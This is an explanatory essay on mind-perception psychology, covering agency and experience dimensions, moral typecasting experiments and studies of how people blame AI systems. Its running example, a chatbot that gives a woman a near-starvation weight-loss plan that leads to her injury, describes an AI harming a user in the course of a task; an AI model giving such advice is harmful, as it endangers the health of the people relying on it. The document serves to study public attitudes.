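# Whether people see AI as a blameworthy agent rather than a victim: mind perception and moral typecasting

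## Agents, patients and reactive attitudes

Mind perception is the attribution of mental capacities to an entity, whether or not it has them. People perceive minds in babies, dogs, companies, gods and now artificial intelligence (AI). The kind of mind they perceive in an entity tends to go with whether they hold it responsible for harm it does and whether harm to it bothers them. Psychologists want to know whether people blame AI systems a lot but feel very little sympathy for them.

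Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how to lose weight before a wedding, and it gives her a plan close to starvation. After nine days on the plan, she faints on the stairs at work and breaks her wrist. That evening her sister, in the next room, hears her shouting at the chatbot in voice mode. It apologises, and she keeps shouting. The sister could blame the chatbot, the company that runs it, or the woman herself, who might have asked a doctor. She would probably pity the woman, who is the only one injured, but some people in the sister's place would also feel a little sorry for the chatbot.

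### Two kinds of mind, two moral roles

People judge minds along two dimensions. *Agency* is the perceived capacity to plan, remember, communicate and control oneself. *Experience* is the perceived capacity to feel things such as pain, fear, hunger or joy. Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner derived this distinction from people's ratings of very different beings in a 2007 survey. Waytz, Gray and colleagues (2010), in *Causes and consequences of mind perception*, summarize it as the capacity to "do" and the capacity to "feel". Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, use the same two dimensions but cite two rival models with three factors each, one of which groups mental capacities under body, heart and mind.

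The two dimensions are useful to moral psychology because each corresponds to a moral role. A moral agent has *moral agency*, the perceived capacity to do right or wrong and so to deserve blame or praise. A moral patient has *moral patiency*, the perceived capacity to be wronged or benefited and so to deserve concern. *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality* (Gray, Young and Waytz, 2012) gives a puppy as an example of a pure moral patient, because people protect it from harm but do not blame it for injustice. A corporation is nearly the reverse, with responsibilities but few rights, and an ordinary adult is both agent and patient. Agency alone does not make something a moral agent, since a route planner can plan but people do not hold it morally responsible.

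The two roles form the *moral dyad*, the pairing of one who acts and one who is acted on, through which people are said to understand moral events. A murder needs a murderer and a victim, as Waytz and colleagues put it, and a donation needs a donor and a recipient. When half of the pair is missing, people look for it. Gray and colleagues mention, for example, a medieval court that tried and hanged a pig found next to a dead child. The weight-loss case contains two dyads. The chatbot first gives advice that harms the woman, who then shouts at the chatbot.

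All of these terms describe how observers perceive others. Gray and colleagues state that their theory needs only a perceived agent and a perceived sufferer, since nobody has direct access to another mind. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) warn that attributing agency to an AI system does not imply that it has experiences, or a welfare that anyone could harm. If the sister blames the chatbot, her blame shows how she sees it, but not whether a chatbot can be responsible for anything. Her wince is also not evidence that the chatbot minded being blamed.

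### Resentment, gratitude and pity

Blame and concern come with feelings, and the usual vocabulary for those feelings comes from *Freedom and Resentment*, a lecture on free will by the philosopher P. F. Strawson (1962). Strawson called feelings such as resentment and gratitude *reactive attitudes*. They respond to the goodwill, ill will or indifference that people show in what they do, and they treat their target as answerable for it. If someone treads on your hand out of contempt, it may hurt no more than if they had slipped while trying to help you, but you will feel a kind and degree of resentment that you wouldn't feel about an accident. Similarly, you feel grateful to a person who meant to do you good, but not to one whose plans happened to benefit you. Indignation is resentment on someone else's behalf.

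Strawson contrasted reactive attitudes with an "objective attitude", which people tend to take towards small children or the severely deranged. "He didn't know" excuses one act and leaves the person as answerable as before, whereas "He's only a child" presents him as someone to manage, treat or train, and not as someone to resent at all. Strawson wrote that "though you may fight him, you cannot quarrel with him". The objective attitude can include fear, repulsion, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment, gratitude, forgiveness or anger.

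When we feel resentment, indignation or gratitude toward something, we treat it as an agent, something that acted and can answer for what it did. When we feel pity or sympathy, we treat it as a patient, something that things happen to. The woman treats the chatbot as an agent if she resents it, and so does her sister if she is indignant. Anyone who sincerely thanked it for a good plan would also have been treating it as an agent, whereas someone who winces in sympathy with it is treating it as a patient.

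The woman's shouting alone doesn't show that she blames her chatbot, because people also shout at printers. A man who swears at a paper jam would deny that the printer owed him any consideration. In Strawson's terms, he is fighting the printer without quarrelling with it, and the woman may be doing only that with her chatbot.

### Three claims that get run together

The idea that people see AI as a culprit and never as a victim mixes three claims, and evidence for one is often taken as evidence for another.

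1. People rate machines higher on agency than on experience.
2. The more agency people see in an entity, the more readily they blame it; the more experience they see, the more concern they have for it.
3. Seeing an entity as a moral agent makes it harder to see it as a moral patient, and the reverse. This is the hypothesis of *moral typecasting*.

Banks and Li found a gap between perceived agency and experience even in a small sample of 46 people, recruited at places such as community fairs, shops and a museum. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants gave AI in general an average of 4.24 for agency and 2.31 for experience. After talking for fifteen minutes with a companion chatbot called Jackie, they rated it 3.92 for agency and 2.29 for experience. The agency scores are high only relative to the experience scores, since 4.24 is barely above the midpoint of the scale. *Mental Models of Autonomy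 and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) summarizes earlier work as finding that people perceive less mind in AI systems than in living things.

The link from agency to blame and from experience to concern rests first on Gray and colleagues' 2007 survey, in which ratings of responsibility went with agency and ratings of rights went with experience. That pattern came from comparing babies, animals, adults and God, so among people judging one AI system, those who see more agency in it won't necessarily blame it more. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, had 199 Americans act as mock jurors in cases where generative AI played a part in some harm. The share of fault that jurors gave to the AI correlated only weakly with how much agency (0.12) and experience (0.11) they saw in AI, and neither correlation was statistically distinguishable from zero.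 These results give the link little support, though the test was weak because the jurors rated the AI tools they use in daily life rather than the systems in the cases.

People can also see some agency in a chatbot without holding it responsible. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, participants rated chatbots as middling on agency (3.77 on average) and low on control over, and responsibility for, their own decisions (2.53). About 31 per cent pointed to the humans behind the system.

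Typecasting is a much stronger idea than either of these. Gray and colleagues observe that theft requires two people, since someone who takes money from their own wallet has not stolen it. They then extend this division from single acts to characters, so that people come to see the agent in one event as an agent in general, someone who does things and does not get hurt. This extension is a psychological conjecture, which Kurt Gray and Wegner tested on human targets in 2009. It does not follow logically from the division within single acts, since the same man can steal a bicycle one day and have his own stolen the next. Nor does it follow from Strawson. He held that the objective attitude can include pity, but this does not mean that pity rules out resentment, and many people both resent and pity a drunken father. Strawson also wrote that the objective and reactive attitudes are "not altogether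 exclusive of each other".

The weight-loss case shows how the first two claims could hold and typecasting still fail. Suppose that before any of this happened, the sister would have rated the chatbot 5 out of 7 for agency and 2 for experience, which is the usual gap. Suppose also that she would blame it less if she thought it a worse planner, and feel sorrier for it during the shouting if she thought it could feel more. The first two claims then hold. Typecasting predicts that blaming the chatbot also lowers her experience rating from 2 towards 1, and so reduces her pity. If she still rates its experience at 2 after the broken wrist, and pities it as little as she would have if the diet plan had been sound, there has been no typecasting. She blames the chatbot a good deal and pities it very little, but the blame did not cause the lack of pity.

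A test of typecasting therefore has to compare how people respond to a machine that did wrong with how they respond to the same machine when it did not. Without that comparison, finding that people blame an AI and feel nothing for it is not evidence of typecasting. If typecasting works by lowering perceived experience, controlling for experience ratings taken after the harm will also remove the effect being tested.

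The test is even harder with machines because their ratings for experience start so low. In the mock-jury study by Nguyen and colleagues, 66 per cent of participants gave AI a zero for both pain and pleasure. An experiment could therefore find no typecasting of machines just because the ratings had no room to fall.

### How researchers measure blame

Most experiments on blame use a *vignette*, a short written or pictured scenario that participants judge. In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) told participants about Taylor, a software developer whose job application an AI system had rejected. Participants then rated, from 0 to 6, how much blame the AI, its developer and the company using it each deserved. Because participants rated each party separately, they could assign high blame to all three.

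Nguyen and colleagues asked mock jurors to divide 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the company deploying the AI, the user and the AI itself. Thirty-six per cent of the jurors assigned some fault to the AI in at least one of the two cases they judged. Fewer than 10 per cent of responses did so in a case about a weight-loss plan, compared with about 40 per cent in a case about a leaked manuscript.

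The researchers then told the jurors that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the 100 per cent again. In the manuscript case, three jurors had each assigned 10 per cent to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. One of them now gave all 15 of the AI's points to the company. Another changed the split to 25 for the victim, 30 for the company and 45 for the user, which lowered the company's share by 10 points. In 71 of the 97 responses that had blamed the AI, some of its share went to the victim or the user instead of the company. Proportional scaling explains much of this, because it raises all the remaining shares. In 26 of 95 responses, the victim or the user gained more than such scaling explains.

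Requiring shares of blame to add up to 100 also makes it hard to study *scapegoating*, a rise in blame for one party that comes with a fall in blame for another who shares responsibility. Every point given to the AI has to be taken from someone else, even if the respondent is no less angry with the company. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, studied whether seeing a mind in an AI raises the blame it gets. According to Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*, a news summary of the work, seeing the AI as humanlike was associated with more blame for the AI and less for the people around it. But when participants rated each party independently, blame for the company did not drop.

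A researcher can also ask participants to choose a punishment, such as a fine, a prison term or, for a machine, a shutdown. Strawson distinguished punishing and condemning from resentment at the start of his discussion because they permit "a certain detachment", so this measure may be less closely tied to anger than its consequences suggest. The choice is even more ambiguous with a machine, since someone who votes to switch off the diet chatbot may want revenge or may only want to prevent more broken wrists.

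A blame rating has the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) uses the example of a hurricane that is to blame for a ruined harbour to separate causal blame from interpersonal blame. Lima and colleagues deliberately left the word undefined, so a participant who gave the AI 4 out of 6 might have meant only that it caused the harm. Even a participant who means moral blame may not feel any. A bank robber can recognise that his partner's heist was wrong and still admire it. Philosophers disagree over whether such a judgment counts as blame. Those who think it is not blame often quote Gary Watson's complaint that reducing blame to judgment would make us "moral clerks", recording faults from a distance. On either view, the judgment is not resentment, because resentment is a feeling.

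Lima and colleagues say in a footnote that they use "reactive attitudes" to mean blame judgments, but their results are a reason not to use the term that way. Resentment is a response to the regard, or lack of it, that someone shows. In some versions of the hiring story, the AI's stated reason for rejecting Taylor was that she is a woman, which would be a very clear display of disregard from a human manager. This explanation increased blame for the developer and the company but not for the AI. A second experiment, set in a hospital emergency room, did find a difference in blame for the AI, but it was slight. These judgments look more like detached record-keeping than resentment, and an experimenter would have to ask about anger to find out whether anyone was angry with the AI.

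## The 2007 survey that separated agency from experience

*Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007), a one-page paper in *Science*, used an online survey to argue that people need two scales to judge minds. The traditional view, according to Harvard University's news account of the research, *What does it mean to have a mind?*, is that people use a single scale that runs from no mind at all to the mind of an adult human.

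### Thirteen characters, two at a time

Respondents compared 13 characters. Seven were living humans: a seven-week-old fetus, a five-month-old baby, a five-year-old girl, a woman who worked in advertising, a male accountant, a man in a persistent vegetative state, and the respondent. The other six were a frog, a family dog, a young chimpanzee, a woman who had recently died, God, and a "sociable" robot called Kismet. Each came with a picture and a short description. The researchers described Kismet as perceiving social signals and responding with its gaze, face, posture and babbling. Respondents were therefore told that the robot could communicate in some way before they rated it, but not whether it could feel anything.

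Each respondent chose one of 24 surveys. Eighteen were about a mental capacity and six were about a personal judgment, such as which character the respondent liked more. In the pain survey, for example, respondents saw two characters at a time and marked on a five-point scale which was more capable of feeling physical or emotional pain. They compared all 78 possible pairs of the 13 characters on this capacity alone.

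People started about 3,400 surveys and completed 2,399, or roughly 100 for each of the 24 questions. They found the surveys through links on psychology websites, and some took more than one. Participants were 64 per cent women, 78 per cent white and 70 per cent Christian, with an average age of 30, so they were not a representative sample of any general public.

### How 18 capacities became two dimensions

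Each character appeared in 12 of the 78 pairs. For each capacity, Gray and colleagues averaged a character's ratings across those pairs and across everyone who took that survey. This produced a table of 13 characters by 18 capacities. They then applied principal components analysis, which finds a few underlying scales that reproduce most of the differences in a large table.

If the characters' scores for hunger and fear rise and fall together, a single scale could replace both columns with little loss. Principal components analysis extends this idea to all 18 columns. The first component is the weighted sum of the capacities that captures the most variance, or spread among the characters. The second is the weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most remaining variance. The researcher keeps the first few components and usually rotates them, redrawing the axes through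 the same points so that each capacity lies closer to one axis. A capacity's correlation with a component is its *loading*, and researchers name components after the capacities that load most heavily on them.

Two components explained nearly all the variance. The first, which Gray and colleagues called Experience, explained 88 per cent and covered 11 capacities: hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy. The second, Agency, explained 8 per cent and covered self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. Some capacities clearly belonged to one dimension, but others fit either, as a selection of the loadings shows.

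| Capacity | Loading on Experience | Loading on Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Pain | 0.89 | 0.41 |
| Consciousness | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Joy | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Thought | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Planning | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Self-control | 0.18 | 0.97 |

Agency's share of the variance looks small beside Experience's, at 8 per cent against 88, because those figures describe the components before rotation. Squaring and adding the published loadings gives each rotated dimension about 48 per cent. When Weisman, Dweck and Markman repeated the survey with 248 new participants in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life* (2017), the rotated dimensions explained 42 and 39 per cent. The large first component before rotation is close to a measure of how much mind a character has overall, since all 18 capacities rise together on it. The traditional single scale of mind therefore captures most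 of the differences among these characters, although it cannot distinguish a baby from a robot.

Respondents saw the baby as high in experience and low in agency, and God as having agency but little experience. They rated ordinary adults high on both and the dead woman low on both. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) places the robot Kismet's agency between the chimpanzee's and the five-year-old girl's, and its experience at about the dead woman's level. Republicans saw less agency in Kismet than Democrats did. But this was one of 23 significant group differences among the 234 that Gray and colleagues tested, and chance alone would produce about 12.

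### Deserving punishment and being hard to hurt

Two of the personal-judgment surveys connected the dimensions to morality. In one, respondents imagined that both characters had caused a person's death and chose which one deserved punishment more. A character's score on this question correlated at 0.82 with its Agency and only 0.22 with its Experience. In the other, respondents imagined that they had to harm one of the two characters and chose which one they would find more painful to harm. Reluctance to harm a character correlated at 0.85 with its Experience and 0.26 with its Agency.

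Kurt Gray explained the first result to Harvard University by pointing to the insanity defence, which excuses people who cannot tell right from wrong. He illustrated the second with the man in the vegetative state. People who see him as having feelings will think it wrong to switch off his life support, while others will have fewer qualms.

If the same pattern holds for machines, people should think a robot like Kismet deserves some punishment when it does harm, because respondents rated it as having some agency. They should not much mind harming it, because respondents rated it as having almost no experience. The punishment they favor should be mild, since Kismet was rated lower in agency than a five-year-old girl, and few people would want to punish a five-year-old severely for causing a death.

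The correlations are also weak evidence about any one character. If the 13 characters came in the same order for agency and for deserving punishment, except that the robot was eighth from the bottom on agency and last on punishment, the rank correlation would still be 0.85. The overall pattern could therefore look as strong as the one Gray and colleagues reported even if people refused to punish the robot at all.

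Thirteen characters are too few to estimate the correlations precisely. If they were a random sample of all the things people might see as having minds, the 95 per cent confidence interval would be 0.49 to 0.94 for the correlation of 0.82 and −0.38 to 0.69 for the correlation of 0.22, so the two intervals overlap. But the sample was not random, since the researchers picked the characters for variety and included only one machine.

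Agency also includes morality, which the survey defined as "telling right from wrong and trying to do the right thing". Morality has the second-highest loading of Agency's seven capacities, at 0.93. Characters who know right from wrong would naturally seem more deserving of punishment, so the correlation of 0.82 between Agency and deserving punishment does not show that planning or memory, the capacities people most readily grant to machines, would attract blame without moral understanding.

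### Two dimensions, or three, or five

Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2016), in *Varieties of experience*, objected that a table of 13 rows and 18 columns is too small for this kind of analysis, which normally needs many more observations than variables. The rows are also not independent, because each comparison raises one character's score only by lowering another's. They argued that the analysis was unlikely to yield much more than one dimension from so little data.

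For their 2017 paper, the same researchers reversed the task by having each participant judge a single entity on 40 capacities, from 0 (not at all capable) to 6 (highly capable). In the first study, 200 people rated a beetle and 205 rated a robot. The researchers chose these two because people disagree about them, and patterns of disagreement show which capacities go together. For instance, someone who thinks a beetle can feel pain may also think it can feel fear, without thinking it can feel guilt.

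Weisman and colleagues found three groups of capacities, which they called body, heart and mind. Body included hunger, pain, tiredness and fear, along with free will and intentions. Heart included pride, embarrassment and guilt, but also telling right from wrong and self-restraint. Mind included seeing, hearing, remembering, communicating and working toward a goal. The same three groups appeared in a repeat of the study, in a version where people rated the beetle and the robot side by side, and in a fourth study where 431 people each rated one of 21 entities, from a stapler to an adult human. Neither agency nor experience appeared as a single group in any of the four studies.

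*How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?* (Malle, 2019) found a similar number of dimensions using different lists of capacities. In the first study, 148 students each rated one of 16 entities, including a rabbit, a city council and the most advanced robot of 2050, on 28 capacities. Of the three dimensions that emerged, Affect, which included hunger, pain, anger and joy, resembled the 2007 survey's Experience. The 2007 survey's Agency split into Moral and Mental Regulation, which covered values, obligations, shame, deliberation and choice, and Reality Interaction, which covered perceiving, knowing, remembering and communicating.

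Malle found three dimensions when participants judged which capacities an adult, a toddler or a robot has, but five when they said which capacities they would want a robot to have. In the second case, affect split into unpleasant states and warm, sociable ones, and moral understanding separated from understanding other people.

### Why the method affects the count

The 2007 survey measured how similarly characters ranked on different capacities. Hunger and fear went together because respondents saw people and animals as having both, and God, Kismet and the dead woman as having little of either. No respondent compared hunger with fear, so the result may reflect only which characters were on the list, rather than a belief that the two capacities are related.

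Averaging also removes the disagreements that Weisman and colleagues relied on. Suppose half of a group thinks a robot can both see and remember, and the other half thinks it can do neither. The two beliefs are correlated in the individual answers, but the robot's average is in the middle of the scale for both capacities, as it would be if the beliefs were unrelated.

Weisman and colleagues tested whether their different result came from the study design or the longer list of capacities. When they repeated the paired comparisons with all 40 capacities and 549 participants, two dimensions close to agency and experience reappeared, so the longer list could not explain the difference by itself. The boundary between the two dimensions did move a little. In their repeat with the original 18 capacities, pride, embarrassment, personality and rage fell under Agency instead of Experience.

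However, Weisman and colleagues pooled the ratings of beetles and robots, so their own three-part result also reflects differences between the two entities. The capacity to do computations had a strong *negative* loading on body, presumably because robots calculate and do not get hungry, while beetles do the reverse. The researchers had planned to analyse each entity separately but later judged the plan flawed because it would miss the main differences between entities. When they did so anyway, the most reliable finding was narrower than the division into body, heart and mind. It was that people distinguish emotional from perceptual experience.

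In defence of the two dimensions, Weisman and colleagues suggest that people use agency and experience to compare kinds of beings, and body, heart and mind to understand what goes on inside one of them. This seems right, but it means the 2007 dimensions describe only how people distinguish between kinds of beings, such as robots and dogs.

Researchers have not agreed on how many dimensions mind perception has. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* cites studies that found one, two or three, and *Perceived AGI* (2026) calls the question "genuinely unsettled" before adopting four for the practical purpose of designing AI systems.

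### Ratings of robots

Ladak and colleagues cite *Psychological Anthropomorphism of Robots* (Kamide, Eyssel and Arai, 2013) as evidence that the two dimensions hold for robots. In that study, 1,200 Japanese participants each saw a photograph of one of eight targets. Six were robots, ranging from a plainly mechanical one to androids that closely resemble particular people, and two were the people the androids were modeled on. Participants rated their target from 1 to 5 on each of the original 18 capacities.

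In Kamide and colleagues' study, all seven agency capacities formed one group, but the experience capacities split into two. One contained hunger, fear, pain, rage and embarrassment, and the other contained desire, personality, consciousness, pride and, less clearly, pleasure. Joy did not fit well in any group. They regard this as a broad replication, and it does support the distinction between agency and experience, but they found three factors rather than two. They suggest the split arose because Japanese participants were sorting robots by social acceptability. That explanation may be unnecessary, since Malle found a similar division between pleasant and unpleasant feelings among online participants recruited through an American platform.

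This study also helps to explain when Agency splits into separate dimensions. Participants rated one target each, as in the later studies by Weisman and by Malle, but Agency remained a single dimension. The most likely reason is that the original list has no questions about seeing, hearing or other kinds of perception, and only one about morality. With so few of these capacities to rate, participants could not show that they distinguish a machine that takes in information from one that understands right and wrong.

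Ladak and colleagues found newer evidence that the two dimensions are distinct. They had 975 Americans rate AI systems, animals, people and objects, without paired comparisons. Ratings of planning and self-control formed one factor, and ratings of pain and pleasure formed another. Merging the factors made the statistical fit much poorer. But the survey had only two questions for each dimension, so it could not have revealed a further division within either. Weisman's distinction between mind and heart would also separate planning from self-control. Ratings of these two may have agreed closely in large part because the entities varied so widely. A rock has neither capacity, for example, and an adult has both.

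### What a divided agency would mean for machines

Whether agency is one thing or two makes little difference for dogs and adults, but robots tend to be strong in one part of it and weak in the other. Participants in the 2017 studies readily accepted that a robot could see things and sense temperatures, but mostly denied that it had free will or could tell right from wrong. *Extraordinary entities* (Weisman, 2022) reviews research showing that people of all ages are comfortable treating robots as able to plan, remember and reason. The evidence on whether people also see them as social and emotional beings is mixed.

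Suppose the injured woman's sister rates the chatbot that recommended a near-starvation diet 6 out of 7 for memory and communication, and 1 out of 7 for self-restraint and knowing right from wrong. Its average agency is 3.5, which suggests a moderate amount of blame. But she will blame it very little if her blame depends on its moral understanding, and a lot if it depends on its competence. The average cannot distinguish these cases, which may be one reason agency ratings predicted fault so poorly in the mock-jury study. A chatbot with a better memory also would not necessarily attract more blame.

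The differences between kinds of experience also matter. A robot that can see and sense heat has experience in the broad sense used by Weisman and colleagues, but these capacities give nobody a reason to pity it. Pity presumably depends on pain, fear and distress. Feelings may also affect blame because, as Weisman and colleagues point out, an observer may want to know whether a wrongdoer feels remorse. People who think a robot can't feel remorse might judge it more harshly, or they might decide that it is not the kind of thing they can blame.

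## The 2009 experiments on moral typecasting

Respondents in the 2007 survey knew little about most of the 13 characters beyond their age, job or species. In *Moral Typecasting*, Gray and Wegner (2009) tested how a person's good or bad deeds affect the mind others perceive in them. All their targets were human, so applying the results to machines is an extrapolation.

Gray and Wegner derive two predictions from the moral dyad. The first is that people should see a moral agent as less capable of feeling pain and pleasure, and a moral patient as less responsible for what he does. The second is that seeing someone in either role should also change how people see whoever is with him. An unremarkable person should seem more capable of earning blame or praise when he is next to an obvious victim, and easier to hurt when he is next to an obvious hero or villain.

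The hypothesis covers good deeds as well as bad ones, which makes it easier to test. People might discount a murderer's pain because they hate him, but they have no such reason to discount the pain of a nun who runs a hospice. If they discount hers too, the cause probably isn't hostility.

### How two uncorrelated dimensions can pull against each other

Typecasting seems to conflict with the 2007 survey, in which agency and experience were separate, uncorrelated dimensions. Gray and Wegner reply that the same results can also be plotted on axes rotated by 45 degrees. One new axis measures how much mind an entity has overall, and the other measures whether it has more agency or more experience. Simplified scores for four of the characters illustrate this.

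| Character | Agency | Experience | Total mind (sum) | Lean towards agency (difference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| God | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Baby | −1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Dead woman | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

(A true rotation also divides the last two columns by the square root of 2, which makes no difference to the argument.)

Across the four rows, the correlation between agency and experience is exactly zero. But God and the baby have the same total, and of those two, the one with more agency has less experience. The same is true in any group whose members have equal totals, because a higher score on one dimension then requires a lower score on the other. Adult humans may come close to having equal totals.

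The rotation shows only that typecasting is compatible with the survey, because the axes of any graph can be rotated. Typecasting adds a claim about how a character's position on the graph changes. Suppose people hear that the adult has robbed a shop, and they now rate him 1.5 for agency and 0.5 for experience. His total is still 2, but his lean has gone from 0 to 1, as typecasting predicts. If they instead rate him 1.5 and 1, they see him as having more agency but no less experience, so they have not typecast him.

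### Broken glass and spilled coffee

Gray and Wegner first compared people whose agency differs for familiar reasons. In one study, 69 participants judged either a five-year-old boy or a 25-year-old man, who had either knocked over a tray of glasses or been cut by a shard. They held the boy less responsible and expected him to feel more pain. In another, 60 participants read about either Chris, an ordinary adult, or Matthew, who had a severe intellectual disability. They held Matthew less responsible for both crimes and rescues, and thought him more capable of feeling pain and pleasure. The result for pleasure is more interesting because people have no obvious reason to think that a disability makes someone enjoy things more.

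In the next study, 38 participants imagined 14 people, some with extreme moral reputations, each stepping barefoot on a piece of glass. For each person, they circled one of a row of faces to show how much it hurt, and rated how much blame or praise the person deserved for their actions in life, on a scale from 1 to 7. Gray and Wegner measured moral agency as the rating's distance from the midpoint, so a 1 for Hitler and a 7 for Mother Teresa both counted as the maximum of 3.

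Across the 14 targets, this measure correlated at −0.67 with expected pain. The correlation was almost the same without the villains (−0.64) or without the heroes (−0.66). It was −0.78 in a repeat of the study, in which participants guessed how long each person could keep a hand in ice water.

Because there were only 14 targets, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the main correlation is wide, from −0.89 to −0.22. The choice of targets probably strengthened the correlation. Gray and Wegner picked six people for their deeds and three for their vulnerability (an orphan, a victim of date rape and a man with Down's syndrome). They didn't pick anyone for both reasons, such as a torture survivor who became a human rights campaigner.

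To test whether moral agency lowers perceived pain, which a correlation can't show, Gray and Wegner wrote stories about two similar men, Michael and Jeffrey, and changed one thing about Jeffrey. Participants compared the men on a scale from 1 ("Definitely Michael") to 7 ("Definitely Jeffrey"), where 4 meant "Can't decide".

| Participants | What set Jeffrey apart | Question | Average distance from the midpoint |
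|---|---|---|---|
| 78 | Genetically less sensitive to pain | Who is more responsible for a car they stole together? | 0.41 towards Jeffrey |
| 50 | Led a walkout over a plan to scrap green policies | Who felt more pain from scalding coffee? | 0.84 towards Michael |
| 42 | Led a push for polluting policies and fired a critic | Who felt more pain from scalding coffee? | 0.36 towards Michael |
| About 50 | Got Michael to leave a restaurant without paying | Who felt more pain from scraped hands? | 0.53 towards Michael |
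| About 50 | Got Michael to book particular flights | Who felt more pain from scraped hands? | 0.09 towards Jeffrey (not significant) |
| 101 | Hid cocaine in Michael's desk to get him fired | Who felt more pain from scraped hands? | 0.27 towards Michael |

The first three rows suggest that the effect runs in both directions. A man who feels less pain seems more responsible for a theft, and a man who takes the lead in something good or bad seems to feel less pain. The coffee accidents were unrelated to what either man had done at work, so participants were carrying a judgment over from one event to another. The result for the polluter is also evidence against the rival just-world hypothesis, which holds that people like to think everyone gets what they deserve. Gray and Wegner point out that, if this hypothesis were right, participants should have thought the worse man suffered more from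 the coffee.

However, comparing two people does not show whose rating changed. Participants may have thought that Jeffrey felt less pain because he was an agent, or that Michael felt more because he was standing next to one. Typecasting allows for both, but only a drop in Jeffrey's perceived pain would show that being an agent makes someone harder to see as a victim. The cocaine story is the hardest to interpret because it makes Jeffrey a wrongdoer and also makes Michael a victim.

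### Moral agency and mere capability

Gray and Wegner used the stories about the restaurant and the flights to test whether people expected Jeffrey to feel less pain from hot coffee just because he seemed stronger. Participants thought he had acted more intentionally than Michael in both stories, and by about the same amount, but they expected him to feel less pain only after he had cheated the restaurant.

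This is the best evidence that typecasting depends on moral agency and not on agency in general, but it is limited. The margin of error on the flight result is about ±0.37 points, so ordinary initiative might have a small effect that the study did not detect. Persuading a colleague to take a particular flight is also a poor example of great capability.

Another pair of stories contrasted the two kinds of agency. Michael had risen from the mail room to run a large software company, while Jeffrey worked in a nursing home and was secretly a psychopath who enjoyed hurting people and animals. Thirty participants rated Michael as more powerful, determined, daring and dominant, and Jeffrey as more capable of evil. Another 35 guessed which of the two was more likely to fall victim to a murderer on the loose. They leaned clearly towards Michael, averaging 2.77 on the seven-point scale. But being a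 likely murder victim is different from being able to suffer. People may have thought that a psychopath would be more suspicious of strangers, or more dangerous to attack.

*Bad guys suffer less (social pain)* (Riva, Brambilla and Vaes, 2016) partly supports the distinction. Participants expected immoral people to suffer less, but information about a person's competence made no difference. The effect appeared only for social pain, not for physical pain, which Gray and Wegner's participants had judged. A reputation for goodness also did not reduce the suffering participants expected, although typecasting predicts that it should.

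### A teacher on a train and pills for the Dalai Lama

Gray and Wegner tested whether seeing one person as a moral agent leads people to see someone nearby as a moral patient, and the reverse. They had 76 participants read about David, a science teacher on a long train journey. He shares a compartment with Alex, who is a decorated Red Cross pilot in one version of the story and a frightened eleven-year-old on his way to an orphanage in the other. Terrorists board the train and torture everyone until the passengers overpower them.

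Participants held David more responsible for the revolt when he was travelling with the orphan than with the pilot (2.46 against 2.07 on a four-point scale). They also thought he would be more sensitive to torture when he was travelling with the pilot (2.07 against 1.54).

These results can be explained without a moral dyad. Someone must have led the revolt, and a teacher is more likely to have led it than a child but less likely than a former army medic. David would probably also look more responsible beside a child who had no misfortunes, but Gray and Wegner did not include such a child.

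In the last study, 83 participants imagined dividing tablets of a drug between pairs of people. Half were told the drug caused a few minutes of pain, and half were told it caused pleasure. There were three tablets for each pair, so participants could not divide them equally without splitting one. Those dividing the painful tablets gave the most to the serial killer Ted Bundy, followed by the Dalai Lama and Mother Teresa, then a teacher and a radiology technician, and finally an orphan and a victim of date rape. One participant explained that, after everything the Dalai Lama had done, "I figure he can take the pain." For pleasure, the order was reversed.

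This result is striking because few people would want to admit to hurting Mother Teresa. However, the instructions reminded participants that some people may be more sensitive to the drug than others, which encouraged them to decide on that basis. The two saintly figures are also a monk and a nun, and participants may have thought that a religious life had trained them to endure discomfort, or that they would volunteer to take the pain in a stranger's place. Stanley and Kay (2024) similarly argue in *The consequences of heroization for exploitation* that calling nurses, teachers or soldiers heroes can make them easier to exploit because the label changes what people believe about these workers' motives.

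Surveys from the University of Kent's *Hard to be a Hero* project (2025–26) also produced results that fit poorly with moral typecasting. The researchers had expected people to be less likely to see heroic workers as victims. Instead, among 840 UK residents, the more heroic an occupation seemed, the more people thought its workers suffered. In a later experiment, participants who read that a job was risky saw its workers as suffering more and as more willing to endure pain. Reading that the job was helpful had little effect on either judgment. Risky jobs really do involve more suffering, so the results for risk are weak evidence about whether heroes seem less sensitive. Helpfulness is closer to a good deed, and it did not produce the drop in perceived suffering that typecasting would suggest.

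### Small effects and a single replication

Most of the effects in the Michael and Jeffrey studies are small. The average in the polluting-policies study was 3.64. The 42 participants would have produced that average if 27 had answered "Can't decide" and 15 had moved one step towards Michael, though the real answers were more spread out. This is a slight lean in a forced comparison, far from showing that people can't see a wrongdoer as a victim. Yet *A feminine advantage in the domain of harm* (2024), a review of research on gender and harm, describes the roles of perpetrator and victim as mutually exclusive.

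Gray and Wegner acknowledge many of their experiments' limits. They asked participants to compare people partly because some effects had been harder to detect in pretests when participants judged one person at a time. Research on AI may have the same problem, since participants often rate a single system. Gray and Wegner also worried that participants could guess what the researchers hoped to find.

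Gray and Wegner used convenience samples, recruiting people on and near a city campus, in dining halls, shopping centres and train stations. The average age in each study was between 20 and 31. All the pain was imaginary, and participants judged how much it would hurt. Gray and Wegner predict that people who are angry with a wrongdoer will have "little sympathy for the devil", but they did not measure anger or sympathy.

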